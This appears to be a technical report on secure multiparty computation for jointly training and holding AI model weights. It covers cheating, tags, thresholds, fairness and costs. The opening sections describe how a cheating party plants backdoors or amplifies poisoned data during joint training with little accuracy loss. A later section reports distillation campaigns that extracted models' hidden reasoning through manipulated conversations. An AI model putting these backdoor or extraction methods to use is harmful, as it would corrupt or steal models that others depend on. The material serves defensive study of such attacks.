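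The backdoor attack was tested in a simulator that trains in plaintext but allows the cheater only the kind of errors it could add in a real protocol. The model was logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Texas (hospital records) and Purchase (shopping histories). The backdoor made the model mistake one class for another whenever a single input feature had a certain value. Over ten runs on each dataset, it worked almost every time. A related attack, which made the model misclassify five randomly chosen test examples, always succeeded. The average drop in accuracy was never more than 2.3 percentage points.

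A loss of that size is easy to overlook, especially since the parties have no untampered run to compare it with. VeilTune lost 1.7 points on Yelp reviews although no party cheated.

#### Neural networks

Parameter transfer fails on neural networks trained from scratch, because two networks can behave identically but have very different weights. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places and keep their connections, the weights change position but the network's output stays the same. A layer of 50 neurons has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent arrangements. A gradient that the cheater computes on its own network is therefore useless on the joint one. Fine-tuning is an exception, since both networks can start from the same pretrained weights. Jagielski and colleagues mention this exception but do not test it. The exception matters for systems like VeilTune, in which the base model is public.

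For networks with one hidden layer, a different method takes over a single hidden neuron and makes it respond to the trigger, whatever its weights were before. Success rates were again very high, and accuracy fell by at most 4 points. Neurons in that layer receive the input directly, so the cheater knows roughly what values they get. In a deeper network, most neurons receive values that depend on weights the cheater cannot see, which would probably make the method harder to use.

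The cheating server can also help a client that has contributed poisoned training examples. Jagielski and colleagues used too few poisoned examples to work well alone and had the server amplify their effect, again to make the model misclassify five particular test examples.

| Network trained on | Success, poisoned examples alone | Success, amplified | Accuracy, poisoned examples alone | Accuracy, amplified |
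|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 36% | 52% | 86% | 75% |
| Texas | 28% | 94% | 58% | 56% |
| Purchase | 36% | 90% | 54% | 41% |

Only the attack on the Texas network would be likely to escape an accuracy test.

Other attacks targeted one party's contribution or the secrecy of the data. In one experiment, five parties held census records from five US states. The cheater tampered with the gradients of the Californian examples, which lowered a neural network's accuracy by 7.2 points for California and 2.7 points for the other states. This required the cheater to know which examples came from California. In another experiment, the cheater tried to identify which Texas records a logistic regression model had trained on. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it identified 76% of those records when it had tampered with training and 3% when it had not. This attack needs access to the finished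 model's predictions, so a group that keeps the model in shares could limit it by controlling who can query the model. The backdoor attacks need no such access during training.

#### How far the results reach

All these models were small, far below frontier size. The simulator used ordinary floating-point numbers and plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam. Jagielski and colleagues expect the attacks to work on larger models, but nobody has shown this for a large network trained from scratch. Even so, the reputation argument depends on tampering being visible, and the tampering was not visible in several of these experiments.

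The parties could partly defend themselves by protecting only the steps most useful to a cheater. In Keller and Sun's system, softmax takes less than 1% of the computing time, so the parties could use malicious security for that step alone without slowing training much. This would stop the amplification of poisoned examples and the attack on the secrecy of the training records, but it would not stop a cheater from adding a fixed gradient. The attack on Fashion-MNIST altered about 1.5 million products, so checking a random 1 in 50,000 of all products would almost certainly expose it. But Jagielski and colleagues do not know how to build such a protocol without either losing the efficiency gain or revealing in advance to the cheater which products the others will check. A cheater might also succeed by altering far fewer products.

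### Shares with tags

Full malicious security prevents all these attacks. The best-known protocol for a dishonest majority is SPDZ, which Damgård, Pastro and colleagues (2012) presented in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*. It withstands cheating by all but one of the parties. Its main tool is the message authentication code, a tag that shows whether someone has altered a value.

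The parties hold shares of a random key α that none of them knows. For every secret x, they also hold shares of x and of its tag, αx. When they publish x, each party multiplies the published value by its share of α and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. These differences add up to αx − αx = 0 if the published value is correct.

In the example below, the parties work modulo the prime 101. The secret is 35 and the key is 20, so the tag is 20 × 35 = 700, which is 94 modulo 101.

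| | Party A | Party B | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value x | 77 | 59 | 35 |
| Key α | 64 | 57 | 20 |
| Tag αx | 30 | 64 | 94 |
| Check numbers if both publish their true shares of x | 12 | 89 | 0 |
| Check numbers if B publishes 64 instead of 59 | 96 | 6 | 1 |

In the last row, B has raised the published value from 35 to 40. Party A computes 30 − 40 × 64, which is 96 modulo 101, and B computes 64 − 40 × 57, which is 6. The sum is 1, so A knows something is wrong. To hide the forgery, B would have to add 5α to its check number. But B knows only its own share of α, so every value of α is equally likely from its point of view. Its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 101. With a 64-bit prime, the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁹.

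B could still cheat by waiting for A to announce 96 and then announcing 5. To prevent this, both parties first commit to their check numbers. A commitment hides the number, like a sealed envelope, and stops its sender from changing it later. The parties open their commitments only after they have exchanged them.

Tags remain valid through the calculation. The tags of x and y add up to the tag of x + y, and multiplying the tag of x by a public number gives the tag of the product. To multiply two secrets, the parties use a triple whose numbers also have tags. They publish only the masked differences d and e, so if these pass the check and the triple is correct, the product is correct. A party can still alter its share of a result, but the share then no longer matches its tag, and the check fails once the parties publish anything that depends on it. The tags protect a value only after its owner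 has shared it, so they do not stop a party from choosing a harmful input.

The parties publish far too many values during training to check one at a time. Instead, they multiply each published value and its tag by a random coefficient, add everything up and check the total. They choose the coefficients by joint coin tossing, which produces random numbers that no single party could choose or predict. Each party commits to a random number, then they all reveal their numbers and add them up. They must do this after publishing the values, because a cheater who knew the coefficients could choose errors that cancel out. Until the check, the parties may be calculating with wrong numbers. This reveals no secrets, because the published values are masked, but the parties must complete the check before opening any result.

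In the original SPDZ, the parties reveal α at the end to finish the check, and after that the tags can no longer detect cheating. Later versions use the check in the table, which keeps α secret, so the same key can protect the weights and optimizer state from one training step to the next.

Many training systems use arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴, which weakens the tags. A cheater who shifts a value by 2⁶³ changes the correct tag by 2⁶³α, which is zero modulo 2⁶⁴ whenever α is even, so the forgery would pass half the time. SPDZ2k, the protocol that Yuca and colleagues used in their strongest setting, avoids this by adding extra bits to the shares and tags. Local truncation no longer works either, because the parties cannot shorten their shares of a tag to match the truncated value, so they need a separate protocol for truncation.

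Genkin and colleagues proposed another defense, which keeps the simple protocol but adds redundant steps to the computation to detect blind errors. Their bound on the chance that an attack goes undetected is proportional to the number of operations divided by the modulus, so a very large training run would need a modulus well above 2⁶⁴.

In SPDZ, the honest parties learn that someone cheated, but not who. They stop the computation, and the culprit can blame anyone else. A party that can't be identified has less reason to fear for its reputation, even when its cheating is almost certain to be detected. Damgård and colleagues write that identifying cheaters is possible, but they did not know how to do it without losing some of the protocol's efficiency. Some protocols for covert parties give an honest party that detects cheating a certificate it can publish as proof. A malicious party cannot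 forge such a certificate to frame an innocent one.

### Checks with an honest majority

When most parties are honest, they can detect altered shares without tags, because the shares contain spare information. In the earlier example of Shamir's method, three parties held the number 7 as 10, 2 and 5, which lie on a straight line modulo 11. If party 3 sends 6 instead of 5, the three points don't lie on a line, and the others know that someone cheated. They can't tell who, since any two points lie on some line. With a fourth party, whose share would be 8, they could identify the false share, because 10, 2 and 8 lie on one line and 6 does not. More generally, if fewer than a third of the parties cheat, the honest ones can correct the false shares and continue.

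Replicated sharing has a similar safeguard. To open a secret, each of the three parties receives the piece it lacks from both of the others and stops if the two copies differ. If only one party cheats, at least one copy is correct.

These comparisons catch an altered share, but a party can also add an error when it computes its part of a product, before the new shares exist. With three parties, only the one that holds both x₁ and y₂ can compute the term x₁y₂, so the others cannot check it directly. This is why the attacks of Jagielski and colleagues also work on honest-majority protocols designed for honest-but-curious parties.

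One way to catch cheating is to do every multiplication twice. The parties hold shares of a random number r that none of them knows, and for each secret x they also hold shares of rx. They compute xy and, separately, (rx)y, then check that the second result is r times the first. A party that adds 5 to the first result would have to add 5r to the second to pass the check, which it cannot do without knowing r. Newer protocols combine the checks for a whole computation into one, so they send hardly more data than a protocol for honest-but-curious parties.

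A fourth party makes checking simpler. Each secret then has four pieces, and each party lacks a different one. Each term of a product can be computed by at least two parties, so they can compare their results. A party that needs its missing piece receives three copies and can use the majority value.

All these checks assume that only one party is corrupt. They cannot stop two parties in a three-party replicated scheme from pooling their pieces.

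### The dealer

FuseFSS and many other fast systems rely on a dealer that supplies the triples or keys and then takes no further part in the computation. The dealer knows every mask, so it can recover secrets if it sees the parties' messages. When the parties multiplied 5 by 7, they published d = 2. Adding the mask a = 3 gives the secret 5, which in training could be a weight.

The dealer must therefore never see the online messages or collude with any of the parties, because they all see those messages. A dishonest dealer can also hand out triples in which c differs from ab, which causes errors in the products. The parties therefore have to trust whoever supplies the triples, even though they turned to MPC because they had nobody they could all trust.

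Some protocols depend even more on an outsider. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) uses a semi-honest third party, which can be one of the clients, to let the servers finish a computation even if some of them cheat. The protocol identifies each cheating server and opens its share to the rest. This works for up to n − 2 cheaters among n servers. With n − 1 cheaters, the only honest server would have everyone's shares and could read the secret.

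The protocol by Genkin and colleagues requires less trust. It withstands either a corrupt dealer or cheating by all parties but one, and it needs no hardness assumption, but it fails if the dealer colludes with a party. With two parties and a dealer, it protects against one corrupt participant out of three, which is the honest-majority case again.

#### Making triples without a dealer

The parties can also make the triples themselves. Each picks its own shares of a and b at random, so nobody knows a or b. They still need shares of c = ab, which again includes products of one party's share with the other's.

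One method uses oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver picks one. The sender does not learn which message the receiver picked, and the receiver does not learn the other message. Suppose A holds 3, B holds 5, and they want shares of 15 modulo 100. For each binary digit of B's number, A draws a random number and offers it as the message for the digit 0. For the digit 1, A offers the same number plus 3, 6 or 12, depending on whether the digit is in the ones, twos or fours place. B picks the message that matches its digit.

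| B's digit | A's message for 0 | A's message for 1 | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ones) | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| 0 (twos) | 13 | 19 | 13 |
| 1 (fours) | 66 | 78 | 78 |

B adds up what it received and gets 134, or 34 modulo 100. A adds up its random numbers and takes the negative, −119, or 81 modulo 100. The two shares, 34 and 81, add up to 15 modulo 100. Random numbers mask all the messages, so B has learned nothing about A's number, and A does not know which messages B chose.

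Damgård and colleagues used homomorphic encryption instead. The parties encrypt their shares of a and b, add and multiply the ciphertexts to get an encryption of c, and decrypt it jointly so that each party ends up with only a share of c.

A cheater can spoil a triple while the parties are making it, so they test each one by sacrificing another. In one version of the test, the parties take a second triple with the same b. Let the two be (3, 2, 6) and (4, 2, 8), modulo 101. The parties toss coins to get a public random number, say 10, and publish 10 × 3 − 4 = 26. They then compute on shares

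10 × 6 − 8 − 26 × 2 = 0

and confirm that the result is zero. If a cheater had made the 6 a 7, the result would be 10. To cancel this, the cheater would have had to raise the 8 by exactly 10, before the coin toss produced that number. The parties then throw away the second triple, because the published 26 links it to the first.

The parties can do without a dealer and leave the online phase unchanged. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this option for a two-party system that currently relies on a dealer. The parties would generate the triples by oblivious transfer and add tags to guard against cheating, but this takes extra work. In Damgård and colleagues' tests with three parties, a multiplication took 13 milliseconds to prepare and 0.05 milliseconds to carry out.

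Making triples this way also requires a hardness assumption, while SPDZ's online phase is unconditionally secure once the triples exist. The assumption has to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing. A party could store the encrypted messages from the preprocessing phase along with the published differences. If it broke the encryption years later, it could recover the masks and then use them to recover the weights.

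## What split custody of weights and optimizer state controls

Tags and other checks keep the shares correct, but a large enough group can still use its shares against the other parties. How large depends on what the group wants to do. Control over a model includes at least five powers: reading, altering, and copying the weights, running the model, and withholding it from everyone else.

In an m-of-n arrangement, any m of the n parties can reconstruct the weights, so the threshold t is m − 1. The table shows the smallest number of parties that can exercise each power without the others' consent.

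| Power | 2-of-2 | 2-of-3 | 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Copy the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Run the model | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Alter the weights unnoticed, protocol without checks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alter the weights unnoticed, protocol with checks | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Withhold the model | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Reading and copying take the same number of parties, because anyone who sees the weights can save them.

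*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) defines shared governance as requiring each party's consent to every forward and backward pass. Two-of-two sharing meets this definition, but the other two arrangements require only a quorum. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists shared governance through MPC as an unsolved problem.

A quorum may need a different protocol to run the model alone, because multiplying Shamir shares by the method described earlier takes 2t + 1 parties, which is every party in a group of three or five. If party 3 leaves a 2-of-3 group, the other two can convert their shares to additive ones. In the earlier example, parties 1 and 2 held the number 7 as 10 and 2, modulo 11, and could recover it as 2 × 10 − 2. Party 1 doubles its share and party 2 negates its share, so each gets 9, and 9 + 9 = 18, which is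 7 modulo 11. They can then continue with Beaver triples without revealing any weights, but with only two parties they can no longer rely on an honest majority.

Two colluding parties in a 2-of-3 group can also change a weight unnoticed. If the weight is 7 and party 3's share is 5, the colluders can change the weight to 8 by choosing the line that has the value 8 at position 0 and 5 at position 3. They then replace their own shares with the line's values at positions 1 and 2, which are 7 and 6. All three shares still lie on a line, so party 3 sees nothing wrong.

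Under Forethought's six-of-nine rule, comparing shares protects even less. Any five shares are consistent with every possible secret, because a polynomial of degree 5 can pass through the five shares and any secret. Four founders could therefore shift a weight by an amount of their choice without the other five noticing, although the four could not read the weight. Tags prevent this if the tag key is shared under the same six-of-nine rule.

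### Choosing the threshold

With an m-of-n threshold, any m parties together can read the model, and any n − m + 1 can withhold it. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold by one makes collusion harder but lets a group with one fewer member block or destroy the model. Making both reading and withholding harder requires adding parties.

Suppose each party has a 5% chance of losing its share and a 5% chance of having it stolen, independently of the other parties.

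| Arrangement | Chance of losing the model | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Real risks are rarely independent. All parties may run the same flawed software, or one government may be able to pressure several of them.

Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts how the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void a 2025 election because one of its three trustees lost his part of the decryption key. The association had required all three parts to count the votes so that no two trustees could collude to read ballots. It then moved to a 2-of-3 rule, which tolerates one lost part but lets two trustees read the ballots. Repeating a large training run because of a lost share would cost much more than repeating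 an election. Backups reduce the risk of loss, but each one is another copy of the share that someone could steal.

### Optimizer state, gradients, checkpoints and seeds

Several other numbers from a training run can reveal the weights or help a party change them, so the parties should secret-share those numbers under the same threshold.

Gradients can reveal both weights and training data. In the single-weight example from the section on training steps, the input was 2, the target 7 and the gradient −2. A party that supplied this example and saw the gradient could divide −2 by the input to get the error, −1. The output was therefore 6, so the weight is 3. The gradient can also reveal data because, for one training example, a weight's gradient is its input times the error passed back to it. If two weights lead to the same neuron and have gradients of −2 and −6, the second weight's input was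 three times the first's. Adding up the gradients of a batch obscures this information but does not necessarily remove it.

**Optimizer state.** Anyone who sees Adam's average m before and after a step can compute the gradient:

g = (m_new − β₁ m_old) / (1 − β₁)

With β₁ = 0.9, if m goes from 0 to −1.6, the gradient was −16. The two averages also determine how far each weight moves. A party that knew the starting weights and saw the optimizer state at every step could add up the moves to get the finished model. One leaked snapshot would reveal much less, mainly the recent direction and typical size of each weight's gradients.

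Altering the optimizer state has lasting effects. With β₂ = 0.999, the value used in VeilTune, half of an error in v remains after 693 steps. A cheater who made v a million times too large for one weight would shrink that weight's updates by a factor of 1,000 and could nearly freeze it for thousands of steps.

A party that obtained a plaintext checkpoint could continue the training alone, on its own data and toward its own goals, after the group had paid for the earlier training. The parties therefore have to protect or delete their shares of old checkpoints too.

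Someone with the seed and all the training data could repeat the run, but would have to redo all the training. The seed alone might also help a cheater use parameter transfer on a network trained from scratch, because the cheater's own network could start from the same weights as the joint model. Jagielski and colleagues did not test this case.

The parties can keep the starting weights secret by each choosing random shares for them and never opening the sum. If at least one party chooses at random, nobody can predict or control the result. The parties must also protect any seeds they use to generate masks, since anyone with a seed could read secrets, as a dishonest dealer can.

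### Copying a model without its shares

Some protocols keep the weights secret but disclose other values during training. Xie and colleagues measured how much these values reveal in three earlier fine-tuning protocols, which train a model owner's secret adapter on a data owner's examples. In SAP, the data owner sees hidden representations, the values that the network's inner layers compute for each token. In PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning, the data owner sees only logits, the scores the network uses to choose an answer.

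The attacking data owner follows the protocol and records what it receives. It then attaches a new adapter of the same shape to the public base model and trains it to reproduce the recorded values. A passive attacker uses only its ordinary batch of 32 examples, while an active one adds 512 public sentences to the batch as extra queries. These sentences do not enter the loss, so the active attacker is still honest-but-curious.

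Xie and colleagues then compared the copy's answers with the original's on test inputs. Their baseline was a local model that the data owner trained on its own labeled examples, without the protocol. The table shows how often the copy and the local model each agreed with the original when the attacker saw a single training step.

| Protocol and opened values | SST-2, local model | SST-2, copy | RTE, local model | RTE, copy |
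|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP, hidden representations | 90.6% | 99.2% | 72.4% | 93.0% |
| PrivTuner, logits | 90.6% | 93.2% | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| PrivTuner, logits, active attacker | 90.6% | 97.8% | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| SecP-Tuning, logits | 88.1% | 91.0% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| SecP-Tuning, logits, active attacker | 88.1% | 94.3% | 72.0% | 82.9% |

Xie and colleagues report a result of about 94% for logits, but this is the SST-2 figure for SecP-Tuning with the added sentences. Using only the logits of 32 examples gave results slightly better than no leak on SST-2 and worse than no leak on RTE.

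The amount of data helps explain the difference. RoBERTa-large computes 1,024 hidden values per token, so a batch of 32 film reviews averaging 17 tokens each yields about 557,000 values, more than four times the number of weights in the adapter. The same batch yields 64 logits, or 1,088 with the added sentences.

A network kept secret from the first training step would be harder to copy, because the attacker would have no public base model and far more weights to find. But training it would take many more steps, and each could reveal information. In these experiments, opening values only occasionally did not help prevent copying, because a single step was nearly as informative as many. Using the last 100 steps instead of one raised the agreement by at most 2.5 points.

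The attack does not break the protocols' security proofs, because those proofs compare each protocol with a trustee that gives the data owner the same values. Parties who want to keep a model secret therefore have to examine everything the trustee would disclose, including figures for monitoring progress. A published loss is one number per step, but a party that supplies the whole batch can choose what that number measures. An average over many parties' examples would reveal less.

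#### Learning from a finished model's answers

A finished model also discloses information with every answer. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a 2026 campaign whose operators extracted the hidden reasoning of the company's models by manipulating conversations with them, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

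Intermediate results are especially useful to someone copying a model. Anthropic trained copies on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. A copy trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

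Raising the threshold does not prevent this kind of copying, because the copier needs only the model's answers. A quorum can limit the number of questions, since nobody gets an answer without it. Recognizing suspicious questions is harder if the parties cannot read them, as in POSEIDON. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defenses, including a classifier for extraction attempts, have cut the data copiers obtain by around 90 to 99%. A group that kept its users' questions secret would have to run such a classifier on shares as well.

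### Opening the finished model

Once training is over, the parties can open the weights or keep them in shares. Opening them ends split custody, because each party that receives the weights can read, alter, copy and run them alone, and the others cannot take them back. If the weights stay in shares, every use requires a quorum and runs more slowly, and the model is harder to inspect because nobody can read the weights.

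Even if everyone has agreed to open the weights, one party may learn them without sending its own share. At the end of the single-weight example, party A held 412,115 and party B held −411,765. If B sends its share first, A can add the two to get 350, which stands for 3.50, and send nothing back. B then has only its own share, a random number that is consistent with every possible weight. Tags don't prevent this, because A has not altered anything. Agreeing to send the shares at the same moment doesn't prevent it either, because A can claim a delay and wait for B's message.

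Cohen, Haitner and colleagues (2021), in *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation*, distinguish three guarantees:

- Security with abort lets a cheater stop the computation even after learning the output, as A does here.
- Fairness lets a cheater stop only before learning anything.
- Full security, also known as guaranteed output delivery, means that a cheater cannot keep the output from the honest parties at all.

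#### Cleve's theorem

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that complete fairness is impossible in general without an honest majority. In the proof, two parties toss a coin by exchanging messages over r rounds. If one quits, the other must still output a bit, so at every point each party has a default bit that it would output if the other quit then. The two defaults are independent before the first message and should agree at the end, so some messages must make agreement more likely.

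A cheater can exploit such a message. It follows the protocol up to that point and computes its own default, a. If this is the bit it wants, it sends the message and then quits. Otherwise it quits without sending the message. Let b be the other party's default before the message and b′ the default after it. A cheater who wants a 0 gets one with probability

P(a = 0 and b′ = 0) + P(a = 1 and b = 0)

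and one who wants a 1 gets it with probability

P(a = 1 and b′ = 1) + P(a = 0 and b = 1)

The bias is the amount by which each probability exceeds ½. Adding the two biases gives

P(a = b′) − P(a = b)

which is exactly how much the message increased the chance of agreement. The protocol has 2r messages, with two cheating strategies for each, and a cheater can also quit before the start. If honest parties agree with probability ½ + ε, the biases of these 4r + 1 strategies add up to at least ε. At least one strategy must therefore have a bias of ε/(4r + 1) or more.

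For parties who always agree when both are honest, ε is ½, so with 100 rounds the bias is at least 0.12 percentage points. More rounds reduce this lower bound but never bring it to zero. The cheater only has to run the normal protocol and choose when to quit, so no hardness assumption can prevent the attack. Cleve extends the result to larger groups by splitting the parties in half and treating each half as one party.

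Fair coin tossing is impossible without an honest majority, so no method can make every computation fair in that setting, although some functions can still have fair protocols. A weaker definition allows a deviation from perfect fairness of up to 1/p for a chosen p. According to *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010), even this is impossible in general when the numbers of possible inputs and outputs are both extremely large, as they are for training data and weights.

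#### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is gradual release. The parties encrypt the finished model under a random key that they hold in shares, give everyone the encrypted model, and then reveal the key one bit at a time, with tags that expose false bits. A party that stops early is at most one bit ahead, so the other party has at most twice as many keys left to try. This works best when the parties have similar computing power. If one party can try keys 1,000 times faster than the other, it can stop with about 40 or 50 bits missing and find the key long before the other does.

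The parties could also release the weights layer by layer. Martic and colleagues measured how much retraining it takes to replace a missing layer, as a fraction of the original amount of training. A party missing one layer might recover this way, but their experiments assume access to all the training data, which a party in joint training may not have.

Identifiable abort ensures that the honest parties can identify at least one cheater if the computation stops early. They can then exclude or punish the cheater, but they may still not get the model. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) requires identifiable abort for audits of a model, so that nobody can block an audit without consequences. For training and running the model, it requires only security with abort.

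An honest majority makes full security possible. Cohen and colleagues explain that the parties first compute shares of the output that any majority can open and that include enough extra information to correct false ones. Two cheaters in a group of five learn nothing if they stop before this step is complete, and afterwards they cannot prevent the other three from opening the result. If they stop early, the honest parties identify and exclude a cheater and try again. With t cheaters, they need at most t + 1 attempts, or three in this case. In joint training, the parties could produce these shares after each step or checkpoint to avoid repeating the whole run.

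Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* gives a method that works with an honest majority and needs no hardness assumption, but relies on a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message.

Forethought's nine founders would have this guarantee only if at most three of them were corrupt, even though the threshold keeps groups of up to five from reading the model on their own. Four or five corrupt founders could wait for the honest ones to send their shares, reconstruct the model and never send their own. The honest founders would then have at most five of the six shares they need to open the model.

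If the parties never reconstruct the weights, nobody can take the whole model this way. A party can still get an answer to its own question and then refuse to help with the others' questions, but it gains only that one answer, and the others can refuse to help with its next question.

### Parties who cooperate only when it pays

*Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) models all parties as self-interested, rather than as honest or corrupt. Each party prefers to learn the secret, and also prefers that few others learn it. A party then never benefits from sending its share. If enough others send theirs, it learns the secret anyway, and if they don't, sending its own share only helps them. If every party withholds its share for this reason, nobody learns the secret.

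Spreading the exchange over several rounds doesn't solve the problem if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody can expect a later reward for cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Halpern and Teague proved that, under their assumptions, no practical mechanism with a commonly known time limit can work. A randomized mechanism without such a limit can work, and it finishes after a constant number of rounds on average.

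A common version of this idea hides the real exchange among fake ones. Each round is real with probability β, and the parties learn whether it was real only after sending their shares. If anyone withholds a share in a fake round, the others stop for good. Suppose the model is worth 10 to a party if everyone gets it, 1,000 if that party alone gets it, and 0 if nobody does. Withholding then yields 1,000β on average, so cooperating is better only if β is below 1 in 100. That means more than 100 rounds on average, and the number grows with the value of having the model alone. To keep each round short, the parties could encrypt the model and exchange shares of the key instead.

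This requires parties to send their shares without seeing the others' first. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) proves an impossibility result for asynchronous exchanges, in which parties need not move at the same time and the game ends as soon as someone knows the secret. Kol and Naor settled for an approximate solution, in which a party can gain only a small amount by deviating. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (Dani, Movahedi and Saia, 2012) reduces the number of messages such schemes need in large groups. If sole ownership of a model could bring great power, even a small chance of gaining it might outweigh the benefits of cooperation.

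### Collusion and slow compromise

Members of a quorum can also secretly reconstruct the weights at any time by sending one another their shares outside the protocol. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe the same problem for shared decryption keys. A quorum can sell a key that does not reveal who sold it, which they call a "risk-free profit". They propose decryption systems in which the key can be traced to its sellers. Weights are harder to trace because every quorum reconstructs the same numbers.

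Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing in 2021 to deal with groups below the threshold that sell their shares. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) defines it using a box held by the buyer, which contains the stolen shares and outputs the secret when given enough others. An investigator can give the box inputs and observe its outputs, but cannot open it.

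For example, suppose that arithmetic is modulo 11 and the box contains party 2's share of the number 7, which is the value 2 at position 2. The investigator enters party 1's true share, 10, and the box computes the line through the two points and outputs its value at zero, which is 7. The investigator then enters a false share, 4, and the box outputs 6. Each input gives a line's value at position 1 and each output gives its value at zero, so the investigator can work out that the lines are 7 + 3x and 6 − 2x. They meet at position 2, which identifies party 2 as the source. Practical schemes must also handle boxes that sometimes give wrong answers, and their evidence must not allow an investigator to frame an innocent party.

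Hoffmann notes in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* that the size of a share in the 2021 construction grows with the square of the secret's size, which would be impractical for a whole model. The 2024 constructions are much more efficient. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) extended tracing to more complicated rules about who may reconstruct a secret, which could include the rules of a treaty that gives some members more votes than others. Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, developed versions that need no hardness assumption.

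Tracing might deter a party from selling its share to a buyer who is still collecting shares. It cannot identify the members of a full quorum, because they can reconstruct the secret and leak only that, which leaves no shares to trace (*Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing*, 2026).

#### Refreshing the shares

An attacker may also break into the parties one after another and collect their shares over several years. To prevent this, the parties can refresh their shares without reconstructing the secret. In the additive example, A, B and C held 7 as 4, 9 and 5, modulo 11. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one party adds to its share and the other subtracts from its own.

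| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| A and B agree on 3 | +3 | −3 | | 0 |
| B and C agree on 6 | | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| A and C agree on 2 | +2 | | −2 | 0 |
| New shares | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

An attacker who stole the old shares of A and B and later steals C's new one gets 4 + 9 + 8 = 21, or 10 modulo 11, which reveals nothing about the secret. Refreshing helps only if the parties delete their old shares, including backups, and the attacker never holds a full quorum of shares from the same period. The parties must also refresh the tags so they can detect someone who adds a number that nobody else subtracts.

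Refreshing shares can conflict with holding parties accountable. Boneh, Partap and Rotem's *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* presents the first digital signature schemes that do both. Each signature identifies the quorum that produced it, even after the group has refreshed its shares. Parties could record who approved each use of a shared model by requiring such a signature, but colluders who secretly reconstructed the weights could use the model without one.

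During training, the shares of the weights change at every step. In VeilTune, each multiplication produces new random shares, so old shares of a weight can't be combined with later ones to recover it. Once training ends, the parties have to refresh the shares in a separate step for as long as they keep the model. Lycklama and colleagues say a large secret state is difficult to maintain and refresh, and cite this as one reason not to keep an MPC system running indefinitely. For a model with a trillion weights, each party would have to store and refresh 8 terabytes of 64-bit shares, or 16 terabytes with tags.

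## The cost beside a frontier training run

Storing shares costs little compared with training on them. The cost of an MPC calculation has four components:

- Computation is the arithmetic that each party does on its own machines.
- Traffic is the number of bytes that the parties exchange.
- Rounds are exchanges that have to happen one after another. Each takes at least as long as a message needs to travel between the parties, however short the message is.
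- Preprocessing supplies the triples, keys and other random values.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. *FuseFSS*, for example, runs the language model BERT-large on 128 tokens of text in 3.0 seconds, with 2.4 GB of online traffic. But the dealer must first supply 37 GB of keys. The projected online time rises to 8.5 seconds on a local network and 23 seconds on a slower one.

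Comparisons between systems are therefore rough. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems that run transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on shares or encrypted data. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable. The systems in the other pairs differed in their model, security guarantee, accuracy or what they counted as resource use.

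### From handwritten digits to language models

The first neural networks trained under MPC were tiny. SecureML's digit classifier had about 118,000 weights. *SecureNN* (Wagh, Gupta and Chandran, 2019) reports that this classifier took about 82 hours to train over a local-area network, and that adding a third server cut the time to about an hour. Keller and Sun's more accurate digit classifier took 3.5 hours.

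Training larger image classifiers became feasible when researchers moved the computation to graphics processors (GPUs). *CryptGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) timed single training steps of VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights. *Piranha* (Watson, Wagh and Popa, 2022) trained a network of this type from start to finish in a little over a day. *Orca* (Jawalkar, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) used function secret sharing between two servers, with a dealer. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, it was 26 times faster than Piranha and sent 98 times less data.

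| System | What the parties trained | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SecureML, 2017 | Digit classifier, 118,000 weights | about 82 hours |
| SecureNN, 2019 | The same classifier | about 1 hour |
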